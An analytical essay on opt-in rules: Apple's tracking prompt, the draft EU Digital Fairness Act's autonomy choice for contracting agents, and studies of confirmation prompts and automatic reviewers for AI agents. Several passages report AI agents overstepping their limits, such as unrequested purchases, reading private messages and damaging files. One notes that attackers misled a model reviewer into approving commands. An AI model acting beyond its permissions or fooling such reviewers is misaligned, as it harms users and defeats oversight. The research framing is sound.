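Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, an app could read an advertising identifier from the iPhone unless the owner had found and turned on the setting that limited this. Advertisers used the identifier to link activity across apps, such as an ad seen in one and a purchase made in another.

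Apple writes the prompt and controls its layout. The app's developer can add a short explanation, but the buttons always read "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and either answer takes one tap. An app can show the prompt only once unless the user reinstalls it. Developers may first explain on their own screen why users should agree, but Apple forbids them to reward people for agreeing or lock features for those who refuse. Users can also turn off all such requests at once. If the user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier, so this part of the rule works even if the app does not cooperate.

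An earlier attempt to protect privacy through a default lacked that kind of control. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would send websites a "do not track" signal by default. Willis recounts that tracking companies promptly said they would ignore it.

Estimates of how many people allow tracking vary. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry reported about 12 per cent worldwide and 4 per cent in the United States. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising results, later put the figure at about 46 per cent of people who saw the prompt. Its competitor Adjust reported about 35 per cent in 2025. These companies cover different apps and count users differently, and all of them serve the advertising industry. Even by the highest estimate, most people refused when allowing and refusing each took one tap.

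The change was expensive for companies that relied on tracking. In February 2022 Meta, which was campaigning against the policy, estimated that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue that year. Users may have gained some protection from fraud as well as privacy. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, by Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), found that after the change, complaints about financial fraud fell in American areas with more iPhone users, compared with other areas.

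Some apps found ways around Apple's opt-in rule. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the rule. Apps could no longer read the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many tracking tools as before. A few worked together to recognise a phone from its other characteristics, which Apple's policy prohibits. Apple could reliably block the identifier it controlled, but had more trouble detecting substitutes.

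Competition authorities objected to Apple's role as both rule-maker and competitor. Apple sells advertising in its App Store, and its definition of tracking does not cover a company's use of data from its own services. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of Apple's tracking prompt but criticised how Apple had applied it. Other companies' apps often needed a second consent screen to comply with European privacy law, so users had to agree twice to be tracked, but refuse only once. Apple at first did not ask for consent to personalised advertising in its own apps, and later asked only once. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request. That month, Germany's competition authority was consulting on changes Apple had offered, including more neutral wording and similar prompts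 for its own services.

### Why some opt-in rules hold

The rules differ in the four ways shown below. Apple's prompt is at one extreme on most of them, so comparing the three markets cannot show how much each difference affected the outcome.

| | Overdraft fees | Cookies | iPhone tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the request | The bank, alongside a standard notice | The website or its supplier | Apple, except for a short explanation |
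| Cost of refusing | Often more sales pitches | Sometimes extra clicks or a fee | One tap |
| Asking again | No general limit | Depends on the website and country | Once per installation |
| Checking the result | Bank examinations and lawsuits | Occasional checks by regulators | The phone withholds the identifier |

The experiments and the TCF pilot give better evidence about the first two differences, because they changed the request but left the choice much the same. Regulating only the wording of a request may not be enough. The Federal Reserve supplied a model form, but banks could still decide when to ask and what to tell customers beforehand. A rule requiring AI assistants to show a prescribed sentence about payments could fail in the same way if the vendor showed it after six screens of terms.

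An email vendor is more like a bank than like Apple, because it benefits when users opt in, has contact with them every day, and can write its own request. The maker of the phone or computer could write the request instead and block payments until the user agrees. But Apple, Google and Microsoft offer their own assistants, so the French objection would apply to them unless their products had to show the same prompt.

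Regulators could check whether an opt-in rule was working by asking users what they had agreed to, instead of relying on the opt-in rate. In a 2012 survey cited by Willis, more than half of the people who had paid a card or cash-machine overdraft fee in the previous year did not believe they had opted in. If users of an email assistant gave similar answers about letting it make payments, its vendor would have recorded permissions that many users did not know they had given.

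## The EU proposal to make users choose an agent's autonomy

The European Commission has proposed that AI agents must ask their users how freely the agents may make contracts. The requirement is in the *Digital Fairness Act*, a draft regulation on how businesses treat consumers, published on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keeping its substance and adding a chapter on digital products. It would apply directly, whereas the directive works through 27 sets of national law. The draft binds nobody until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and they may change it.

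Articles 26 and 27 contain the rules on agents, and Article 3 defines which software they cover. The choice they give users is whether an agent may complete a contract without asking, not whether the agent is on.

### Which agents the rules cover

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as making a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, adds that AI systems under human oversight still count. The definition depends on what the software can do. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a system stays within the rules even if its user approves every purchase, so a vendor could not avoid them by adding a confirmation prompt. The definition may also cover tools without AI, such as a program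 that reorders coffee whenever stock falls below a fixed level.

The duties fall on the business that offers the system to consumers, such as a shop with its own assistant or a company whose agent buys from many shops. They apply whatever the business's size or location, if it targets consumers in the EU. The vendor of the email assistant in the earlier example would owe them to people who use it privately. An employee using an assistant at work is not a consumer, so the rules would not help someone whose employer's software starts ordering supplies. Article 26 also excludes financial services.

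### The choice at first use

When consumers first use such a system, they must expressly choose one of three settings:

1. The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
2. The agent asks for confirmation of some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
3. The agent makes contracts without asking.

The second and third settings are standing permissions. Consumers can change their choice at any time, and the business must provide controls that are easy to find and understand. It must also confirm the choice on a "durable medium", meaning a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. Before asking for approval, the agent must show the contract's key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

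The record could help people who, like many overdraft customers, do not realise they have opted in. A user who receives an email stating "your assistant may buy without asking" can spot a mistake and correct it. The record proves which setting someone selected, but not that they understood it.

An express choice seems to rule out a preselected setting. A user who presses "Continue" with the third option already marked has done no more than the people who left Planet49's box ticked. By the same reasoning, the natural reading of "expressly" is that someone who closes the screen has chosen none of the three settings, and the agent should have no permission to make contracts. A vendor might still argue that silence leaves the vendor's own setting in place, so a sentence in the final law ruling this out would be useful.

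The words "first use" are harder to apply to an assistant that arrives in an update and starts working by itself. It may place an order before the user has used it in any ordinary sense. The rule protects that user only if "first use" means the first time the assistant could make a contract, rather than the first time the user opens it.

The second setting also depends on which criteria the vendor offers. If a user sets a maximum of €50 per contract, the agent could still place ten orders for €49 each, unless the vendor also offers a monthly limit.

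### Agents that earn money from the seller

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and obtain the user's confirmation, even if the user chose never to be asked.

Suppose the email assistant finds the same printer ink at two shops, one of which pays the assistant's vendor a 5 per cent commission. Under the third setting, the assistant could order from the other shop immediately but would have to ask the user before ordering from the shop that pays the commission. Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. It is narrower than the fiduciary duty Van Loo proposes, because the agent may still recommend the shop that pays. But it is easier for a regulator to check, by looking at whether there was a commission and whether the assistant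 asked first.

The rule gives vendors a reason to charge users rather than sellers, since an agent paid for by subscription can act with fewer interruptions. How the rule applies to a shop's own assistant is less clear. The shop profits from every sale the assistant makes, so each sale seems to involve a conflict of interest. If the rule treats this as a conflict, the third setting would be almost meaningless for such assistants. If it doesn't, the rule would be stricter on an independent agent that earns a small commission than on a retailer's own agent.

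Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. This partly answers Busch's earlier complaint that sellers cannot follow rules designed for screens when two programs trade directly. Consumers keep their rights when they use an agent, even one that acts without asking them.

Legal 500 compares the proposal's premise, that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer, with an American ruling from about three months earlier. A federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held that, on the evidence before it, the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. The premise fits cases where someone tells an agent to buy shoes, but it fits a default-on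 assistant only after the user has given it some direction, which the choice at first use would supply.

### What the email assistant could still do unasked

The choice concerns contracts, so it would apply to few of the assistant's actions. The answers below are judgments about a draft that no court has interpreted.

| What the assistant does | Would the three-way choice apply? |
|---|---|
| Orders printer ink | Yes |
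| Accepts a decorator's quote by email | Probably, since the reply makes a contract |
| Pays an invoice for finished work | Doubtful, since the contract already exists |
| Cancels a broadband subscription | Probably not, since this ends a contract |
| Sends any other reply, publishes a post or deletes mail | No |

The most important uncertainty is whether the choice would cover payments. In practice it would when an order and its payment happen together, as they often do. But an emailed invoice is usually for payment under an agreement the user has already made, so the choice might not cover paying it. EU consumer law also treats payment services as financial services, so a vendor could argue that the exclusion in Article 26 applies. If Parliament and the Council want users to decide whether an assistant may pay bills, they would do well to mention payments explicitly.

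Replying, publishing and deleting can be just as hard to undo. An assistant doesn't make a contract when it sends a salary spreadsheet to the wrong person or empties an archive. Even if the choice covered every payment, it would not apply to most of the unwanted actions in the earlier invented example, though it might apply to the most harmful ones. The vendor could also leave the assistant on by default for actions the choice doesn't cover, subject to data protection law and the general consumer rules.

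### Why addictive features get only an off switch

Article 17 is weaker on features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily visits and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let people turn these features off.

The Commission had considered requiring companies to disable addictive design features by default for everyone. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, replies that enjoying a service does not mean wanting a company to keep testing ways to hold one's attention. She also notes that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted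 such features to be opt-in. This figure is a weak measure of public opinion because people choose whether to answer consultations and it leaves out everyone who opposed action, but it shows that the Commission chose less than many supporters of regulation wanted.

Both of the Commission's reasons have some merit. People who like autoplay would have to find a setting, and a video service could lose advertising revenue. But turning autoplay off by default would disrupt the business only if many people left it off. The concern about disruption therefore depends on defaults strongly affecting use, which is also a reason to doubt that an off switch would protect many people.

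The proposal handles inaction differently in different markets:

| Product or feature | What happens if the consumer does nothing |
|---|---|
| Paid virtual currencies in products used by minors | They stay off until a parent approves |
| Free trial of a subscription | It does not become a paid contract |
| Agent that makes contracts | The consumer has to choose a setting at first use |
| Addictive features | They stay on |

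One possible explanation is that a purchase has a price and happens at a definite moment, so a company can ask the user about it clearly, whereas endless scrolling causes harm gradually. That would justify a stricter rule for agents that buy things. It would also support one for agents that send or delete things, because those actions happen at a definite moment too.

Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will repeat the history of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people until politicians weaken the law. She adds that companies might use an off switch to defend a manipulative feature. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the proposed rules could become the new cookie banner. The choice of an agent's autonomy carries less of this risk because users make it once for each agent rather than on every website.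 Requests to confirm individual contracts could come far more often.

### Deceptive screens

A vendor that profits when its agent buys freely has a reason to steer users towards the third setting. Article 10 would limit this steering by banning interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in any other way likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this would close a gap in the Digital Services Act, whose similar ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, including an email vendor.

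The proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of them deceptive designs. The ten include fake notifications, false signs of scarcity and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Three others could easily appear on a screen that asks how much an agent may do alone:

- **Hiding the alternatives.** A large button reads "Handle everything for me", while the other two settings look like small print.
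- **Treating refusal as a mistake.** The label on the first setting reads "No, I prefer to waste time".
- **Asking again to reverse a decision.** A user who wants to confirm every contract gets a weekly suggestion to stop.

The last of these would have mattered in the overdraft market, where repeated requests wore some customers down. The list would be harder to apply to the way TCF timed its question. Article 29 might help, since it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules.

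Turning a feature on by default is not one of these practices, so a regulator who objected only to the default would have to rely on the general ban and show that the default was likely to distort economic behaviour. The draft would make one step easier by stating that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". The regulator could then point to a decision even by a user who never changed the setting.

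The Commission could add to the list of deceptive designs without a full new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's power to create outright prohibitions this way is likely to be disputed, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

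### Fines of up to 6 per cent

The Commission currently coordinates consumer cases but leaves enforcement to national authorities. Under the proposal and a companion law, it could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, national law would still have to set the maximum fine at 4 per cent or more of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €1 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €40 million.

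Breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. If a vendor left out the choice screen, an authority would only have to show that the vendor never offered the choice, without proving that this changed what the average consumer did.

A fine does not settle who pays for an unwanted order, which would still depend largely on contract law.

### Reactions and progress

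Consumer groups had asked for something like Article 26. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, told the Commission that people in automated contracts may not have actively consented and may have been misled by default settings, and it asked for explicit consent mechanisms. The proposal provides such a mechanism for contracts but not for the assistant's other actions.

Technology companies argued in the consultation that the EU already had enough rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, blamed uneven enforcement, and Bitkom's *Consultation DFA* (2025) warned that German companies could face overlapping or contradictory duties. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument has merit for deceptive design, which Domínguez de Olazábal agrees existing law often forbids,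 but she considers a blacklist necessary because complex legal assessments have not stopped it. The industry's argument is weaker for agents, because existing law does not clearly settle how a program can consent to a purchase for its user.

Academics have been more favourable. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave separate reactions in *Digitalregeln* two days after the proposal was published. Busch, whose work on agents is cited in the Commission's impact assessment, called the proposal the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. He said the rules on shopping agents were especially important for keeping consumers in control. He had earlier suggested that agents might need confirmation above a certain value, but the draft lets each consumer set the limit or have none. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents.

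Making the Act a regulation could also limit what national governments do about the actions Article 26 leaves out. Dolejš reports that member states would have little room for stricter rules. A country that wanted to require opt-in for agents that send or delete might have to show that its law had a different aim from the Act.

The proposal now goes to Parliament and the Council, which had not taken positions when the proposal appeared. Agreement may take a long time, since governments needed eleven months just to settle their position on the Digital Omnibus. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces. The act is expected to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

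## Whether confirmation prompts stop unwanted actions

The EU proposal would let users confirm every contract their agent makes, but this protects them only if they refuse the contracts they don't want. Once an agentic feature is on, a vendor can also authorise actions without asking each time, by having a model decide which ones to refer to the user or by applying the user's standing permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three methods and found that people who had set their own rules let through the most overreach.

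### Yan's experiment

In August 2026 Yan recruited Americans who did not work in the software industry and paid them $10 each to supervise a scripted AI assistant. The analysis covers 113 participants. The assistant took 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel to the airport and trip planning. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

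Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions. One group allowed or refused each action. For another, eight actions ran automatically and ten needed the person's approval, based on a language model's assessment before the study. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private data. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically for that group.

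| | Asked each time | Model review | Standing permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6 per cent | 53.9 per cent | 39.6 per cent |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing permissions blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking each time, with a 95 per cent interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions, so those that blocked more overreach had not simply refused everything.

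Standing permissions did little to prevent overreach because most of them still required the participant to decide each time. Of the 140 rules participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them (66.8 per cent). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

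| Overreach action | Asked each time | Model review | Standing permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
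| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All prompts for overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter, so it may be missing those most opposed to an action, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people with standing permissions, 31 saw a prompt for the travel insurance and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would have been 54 per cent, compared with 35 per cent among people who were asked each time. If the standing-permission group had approved each action at the same rate as the people asked each time, it would have blocked about 61 per cent of overreach, so the difference arose almost entirely at the prompts. People who had set rules may have felt protected by them and examined each request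 less closely, but Yan's data cannot show why they approved more.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone offered travel insurance may decide to buy it. Without the airport call, the approval rates are still 32, 40 and 61 per cent. People also approved things they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. The standing-permission group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for kinds of overreach to which they had answered "never".

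The result for model review reflects people's decisions more than the model's, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to them. If the model had blocked actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride.

Yan worked alone, and the simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. The four categories were also broad. Users had good reason to choose "ask" for spending, because a single rule had to cover both the ride they wanted and the lounge pass they had not asked for. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private data, where both actions were overreach, perhaps because they could not know what requests would come.

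Yan also assigned all later recruits to standing permissions, to bring that group closer in size to the others. This weakens the random assignment but does not seem to have produced the result. Among the 94 participants recruited before the change, standing permissions blocked 25 points less overreach than asking each time, though only 16 of them had standing permissions.

### Approval habits in real use

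Programmers have used agents with confirmation prompts for longer than most people, and they approve nearly all the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests; an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But people may also stop paying attention as requests accumulate, a problem familiar from cookie banners that researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

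To test whether users approve permission prompts because the commands are harmless or because they aren't paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

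The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work for hours without interruption. Still, its testers' 13.6 per cent rate of stopping unwanted actions is far below the 59.6 per cent in Yan's experiment. Shell commands are harder to read than Yan's plain descriptions, and the one dangerous command came among routine ones, whereas seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach. People probably look harder when they often find something wrong. If the email assistant from the earlier example asked before each of its 970 unwanted weekly payments, users would let through about 390 at Yan's rate and about 840 at Anthropic's. An assistant that is usually right would be closer to Anthropic's conditions.

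Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often prompts work.

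### Letting a model approve actions

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with automatic review, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced as an option in March. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Unlike the model in Yan's experiment, this reviewer can block an action itself. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

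Model reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the reviewer where the stakes are high.

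OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses a similar system. It runs most commands in a restricted environment and has a second agent review requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713, and only three of the seven refusals led the agent to stop and ask the user. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases of overreach. The paper also reports that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

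These results come from the companies that make the products, and they concern programming. A reviewer can often tell from a command alone that it would delete a database. The reviewer would have more trouble judging whether an email assistant should pay a decorator, because an invoice the user owes can look the same as one meant for a neighbour.

### Making prompts more informative

People can refuse more unsafe actions if the prompt shows why each action is unsafe. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step hides the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt for such cases on 80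 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

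Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain was uncertain, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The best prompt also took twice as long to answer as the simplest one. Someone who answered 100 prompts a day at these speeds would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would probably start skimming. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the participants had more reason to stay alert than most users would.

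### What OpenClaw users ask for

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. For each post, the model identified what the user cared about and whether they had got it. Users had got what they cared about in 68 per cent of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 29 per cent of posts about the work of supervising it.

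Users objected less to approval prompts themselves than to repeated prompts and prompts they could not see. One user kept getting permission prompts for things they had already asked the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the prompts never appeared. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest that an approval should remain valid within the limits the user set, and that requests should arrive through the chat app the user already uses.

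They also recommend spending ceilings that the agent cannot exceed. One user set an alert for heavy use but still could not keep usage down, because an alert arrives only after the agent has spent the money. They recommend narrow default access to files and accounts, which users can widen.

Ma and colleagues did not test these proposals, which they derived from complaints. Early adopters chose to post those complaints, and one person may have written many of them. The researchers also say their data do not show that a narrower default would have prevented any incident.

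### Alternatives to asking each time

Lasting approvals can be dangerous if they cover too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that limits approvals to particular folders, recipients or kinds of action. The test replayed 50 real programming sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. An ordinary "always allow" setting flagged none of them, Claude Code's automatic review caught 2.1 per cent, and the new system caught 95.5 per cent. The comparison favours the new system, because its designers decided what counted as going beyond an approval and built the system to detect that. Automatic review is meant instead to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

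The designers also tested the system with 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants gave a lasting approval in 46 per cent of their decisions when they could limit its scope, compared with 13 per cent when it covered a whole tool. Yan's participants may likewise have chosen "ask" so often because the alternatives were too broad. People may also find it easier to set a rule when looking at an actual request than before the agent has done anything.

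Hard limits, which the agent cannot override, have also been tested on a small scale. The same 16 people wrote 48 limits in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, and the system enforced 45 of them. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague. This shows that software can enforce such limits, but not that people will choose useful ones. In Yan's experiment, only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private data, though it would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with the user's tasks. Neither study tested a spending ceiling.

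Delaying an action would give users a short time to cancel it. Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions but has not tested one. A countdown would avoid interrupting people who are content with the action, but it would protect only those who notice it. An assistant that pays a bill at three in the morning would need to wait much longer than a few seconds.

Researchers have tested undo in software, but not its effect on users' losses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by whether software can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change, recover with difficulty, or not recover at all. Its experiments confirmed several recovery methods but found exceptions, including one in Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The paper concludes that, besides an undo command, software needs a record of the earlier state and a way to restore it without destroying later work.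 In *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent that operates apps through their screens successfully resumed its task in about 70 to 73 per cent of the test runs in which it tried to recover from a mistake. Those tasks were all reversible, and the paper recommends explicit confirmation for irreversible actions.

Grouped review asks people to check several steps together. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that made mistakes while shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Checking at selected points took 13.5 per cent less time than checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Most of the saving came from catching early mistakes before the agent built on them. The study measured time, so it does not show whether people would block more overreach.

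Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is another form of grouped review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. An email assistant could combine grouped review with a delay by holding the day's payments until the user had checked them in one list, but none of these studies tested that arrangement.

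## When requiring opt-in is justified

An opt-in rule wastes users' time when they approve prompts out of habit, and it deprives them of useful help when the assistant stays off. Whether the rule is justified despite these drawbacks depends on how many people want the feature and how much harm an unwanted action would do. The assessment is different for switching on a whole feature than for letting it take a particular action.

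### Choosing a default for the whole feature

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American financial company that had required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Only about 5 per cent failed to return the form. In November 1997 the company switched to a telephone system that enrolled only employees who called. Three months after being hired, employees who had been required to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to be enrolled than those hired after the switch, who took up to 30 months to reach similar savings rates. Most of the other changes to the plan made joining more attractive, so the form's true effect may have been larger.

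Carroll and colleagues also modelled a planner who wants the best for employees but cannot see what each of them needs. Leaving the default takes effort, and people put it off. In the model, a single default works best when most people want similar things, and an active choice works best when they want different things and tend to procrastinate. A default becomes more attractive if people understand their own interests less well than the planner does.

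In this model, a default that suits someone slightly badly can harm them more than one that suits them very badly, because they never get round to changing it. An assistant that sometimes misfiles a newsletter may annoy its user for years, whereas if it pays a stranger's bill, the user will turn it off the same day, but only after losing the money.

A simpler calculation covers the email assistant. Let *w* be the share of users who would want it, and *m* the share who never change a setting. People who want the assistant but don't have it miss a benefit *B*. People who have it but don't want it suffer harm *H*. Changing the setting costs *s* in time and effort, and answering a compulsory question costs *t*. Compared with a world in which everyone effortlessly gets what they want, the average cost per user is:

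- **Default-on:** (1 − *w*)(*mH* + (1 − *m*)*s*)
- **Default-off:** *w*(*mB* + (1 − *m*)*s*)
- **Active choice:** *t*, if everyone chooses correctly

When the assistant is on by default, it burdens only the people who don't want it. Most of them leave it on and suffer the harm, while the rest make the effort to switch it off. Having it off by default instead burdens the people who do want it, since most of them miss out on the benefit and the rest have to switch it on.

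The table uses invented numbers. Seventy per cent of users want the assistant, 90 per cent never change a setting, the benefit is $10, and switching and answering each cost $1.

| Average cost per user | Harm of $40 | Harm of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default-on | $10.83 | $0.57 |
| Default-off | $6.37 | $6.37 |
| Active choice | $1.00 | $1.00 |

When the harm to each unwilling user is $40, default-on is the worst option even though most people want the assistant, because that harm is four times what each willing user gains. Default-on is the best option when the harm is $2, but it becomes worse than active choice above about $3.60 and worse than default-off above about $23.50.

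Active choice looks good partly because the formula assumes that nobody answers wrongly. If one user in ten answered wrongly, the cost of active choice in the $40 column would rise to $2.90. If a slanted question got everyone to say yes, and nobody changed their mind later, the cost would be $13, which is more than the cost of simply turning the assistant on. A motivated company may push hard for that answer, as the overdraft rule showed.

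The formula also assumes that willing and unwilling users are equally likely to leave a setting unchanged, that everyone in each group gains or loses the same amount, and that nobody else is affected. A vendor will not know *w* in advance, but could estimate it with the active-choice experiment described earlier.

An opt-in rule would normally let vendors offer users an active choice, since the assistant stays off until the user says yes. Vendors that profit when users turn it on have good reason to ask. If they ask fairly, the rule may cost each user closer to $1 than $6.37.

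### Deciding whether to ask about one action

Once an assistant is on, it still has to choose whether to act, ask or do nothing each time a message arrives. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide. Horvitz's test program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low and asked the user if it was higher. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

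The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose acting correctly saves the user $1 and acting wrongly costs $4. Acting is better than doing nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. If acting wrongly costs $99, the threshold is 99 per cent. Asking is useful at intermediate probabilities, because a needless question usually does less harm than a wrong action. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when unsure. If LookOut could not determine which day a meeting was on, it showed the most likely week. An email assistant could similarly leave a draft instead of sending a reply.

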